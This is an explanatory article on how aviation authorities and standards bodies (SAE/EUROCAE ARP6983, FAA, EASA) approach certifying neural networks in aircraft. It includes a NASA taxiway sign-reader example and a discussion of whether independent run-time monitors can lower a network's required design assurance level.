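SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE are writing a shared standard, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe, that would let a manufacturer use the same evidence in both places. An SAE ballot that ended in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments, and the planned publication date of June 2026 has passed. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026 and a meeting on 7 December.

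The first issue covers only models trained on labelled examples before installation that do not change in service. Applicants can't use it if the safety assessment requires more than Level C. This would exclude a landing network whose failure could destroy the aircraft, unless the surrounding design lowers the level the network needs.

As of the August 2025 draft, the standard did not cover information security or, therefore, resistance to deliberate adversarial inputs. The committee had just created a subgroup to look for gaps in this area, and the subgroup's draft report is due on 31 December. The standard leaves overall system design to existing standards, which already cover conventional monitors and backups. The presentation gives no general false-alarm limit for monitors. A manufacturer would derive one for its own function, as under F3269.

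Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA considers the draft too focused on the development process and not enough on the finished network. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics, including expected error, confidence and *sensitivity*, meaning how much the output changes when the input changes. Sensitivity is the closest of these to adversarial robustness, but an average figure could hide the few severe weaknesses that matter under attack.

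### What authorities have accepted

The clearest approval of a neural network so far is for a Collins Aerospace function that recommends efficient cruising altitudes to the pilot. It uses a small network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computing. The FAA agreed on a way to show compliance, recorded in an *issue paper*, a formal agreement on a question that existing rules do not settle. Collins chose the function for its low risk. It is Level D, and the pilot decides whether to take the advice. The approval does not use a monitor to compensate for lower assurance, and the network received no reduction in assurance for being only one part of the software.

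This is a useful precedent for the paperwork but a weak one for cameras. Goodloe distinguishes networks that replace a known algorithm from networks used for perception. Developers can compare every test output from the first kind with the original algorithm's output, but a camera function has no such reference.

EASA expected its first formal approvals by the end of 2025, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. EASA's September 2026 paper describes guidance, research and proposed rules, but no approved application.

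Neither authority appears to have accepted F3269 as enough to approve a learned perception function on a crewed civil aircraft. A manufacturer can propose it as part of a project, and the authority decides whether it is sufficient.

Drone rules come closer. SORA, the risk assessment method that EASA accepts for many drone flights, requires an operator flying near a crowded area to show that the drone will stay out of it. Where the rules require strong containment, software must meet a recognised standard if an error in it could directly cause the drone to escape. An ordinary autopilot may therefore fly the drone if an independent, well-built system guards the boundary and can end the flight. This is in substance run-time assurance, as on the German cargo drone with a geofence. However, an aircraft carrying passengers cannot use ending the flight as its recovery function.

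### A low-criticality case from NASA

The same network can need very different design assurance levels depending on its use. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, from NASA's Ames Research Center and the Technical University of Munich, show this with an imaginary product in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*. The network in their example finds airport signs in camera images so that other software can read them.

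| Use of the sign reader | What it does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot aid | Reads signs aloud | D |
| Safety monitor | Warns the pilot at a sign such as "do not enter", then brakes if the pilot does not react | C |
| Autonomous taxiing | Tells the aircraft where it is and where it may go | B or A |

They argue that developers can meet the Level D objectives of DO-178C if they treat the training images as part of the requirements and review them accordingly. They built a prototype from 500 simulated images of four airports, keeping 30% for testing, and added about 50 frames from real taxiing videos.

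This evidence is reasonable for a pilot aid, since a pilot who hears the wrong sign can look out of the window, but it would be weak evidence for anything more. Even with no mistakes on 150 test images containing one sign each, the true miss rate could still be 2%. The team also shuffled all the simulated images before dividing them, so the simulated test gives little indication of how the system would perform at a fifth airport.

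The second use reverses the arrangement in F3269 by having the learned network monitor the pilot. False alarms then matter a great deal, but the network's requirements do not limit them. The requirements specify an average "precision" above 95%, defined as correct detections divided by the number of signs actually present. A network that found every sign would score 100% even if it also reported many that did not exist.

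Suppose such a monitor wrongly detects a "do not enter" sign in one image out of 1,000. If a single image were enough to trigger an alarm, a monitor processing ten images a second would raise about six false alarms in a ten-minute taxi. Someone with a printed sign could trigger one at will. The pilot can override the brakes or switch the system off, which is part of the reason for assigning it Level C.

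### Whether a monitor should lower the network's level

Advocates of run-time assurance can find support in the conventional standards for assigning the network a lower level. Under ARP4754, SAE's standard for developing aircraft systems, two independent parts may share responsibility when only errors in both could cause a catastrophe. The developer can build one part to Level A and the other to as low as Level C, or build both to Level B. A landing network with a Level A monitor could therefore need only Level C, the most stringent level the new machine-learning standard covers. Without this arrangement, there is no accepted way to approve the network.

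Goodloe's paper offers some further support. A designer can sometimes write a checkable requirement for the system around the network, such as staying inside a geofence, even though nobody can write one for whether a classifier has correctly recognised a bluebird.

EASA and the FAA are more cautious than F3269, which sets no minimum level for the complex function. EASA will at first accept no learned parts at Level A or B, and Bezzecchi and colleagues say it does not allow a learned part's level to be reduced simply because the part belongs to a larger system. It is less clear whether an independent monitor outside the learned part may lower the level assigned to that part in the first place.

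The caution is technically justified. The lower level depends on independence, and ARP4754 requires developers to show that one error cannot affect both parts, so they look for shared software, requirements and hardware. The taxiing system's network and vision monitor might pass much of that analysis because they use different code, even though one painted line could deceive both. If the security process does not cover the painted line either, the developer receives credit for independence that nobody has tested against an attack.

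EASA's guidance also removes some of the freedom that makes a lower level attractive. Developers must be able to trace each version of the network from the raw data to the finished model, and the approved version stays fixed. A manufacturer that retrains the network after an attack would have to produce much of this evidence again, whereas F3269 is meant to allow retraining with little effect on the approval.

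False alarms also limit how far a monitor can lower the level required of the network. Under ARP4754, the less rigorously developed part must still meet the level required by the worst effect of its own errors. A monitor can stop a wrong runway position from causing a crash, but only by taking the function away. If losing the function is minor, as on a wide taxiway where the aircraft can stop, Level C is more than enough. If losing it a few seconds before touchdown would be hazardous, because no pilot is on board and the go-around might not succeed, the network needs Level B however good its monitor is. The new standard does not cover Level B, and EASA will not yet accept a network at that level. The manufacturer would have to find a safer recovery function before a monitor could justify a lower level for the network.
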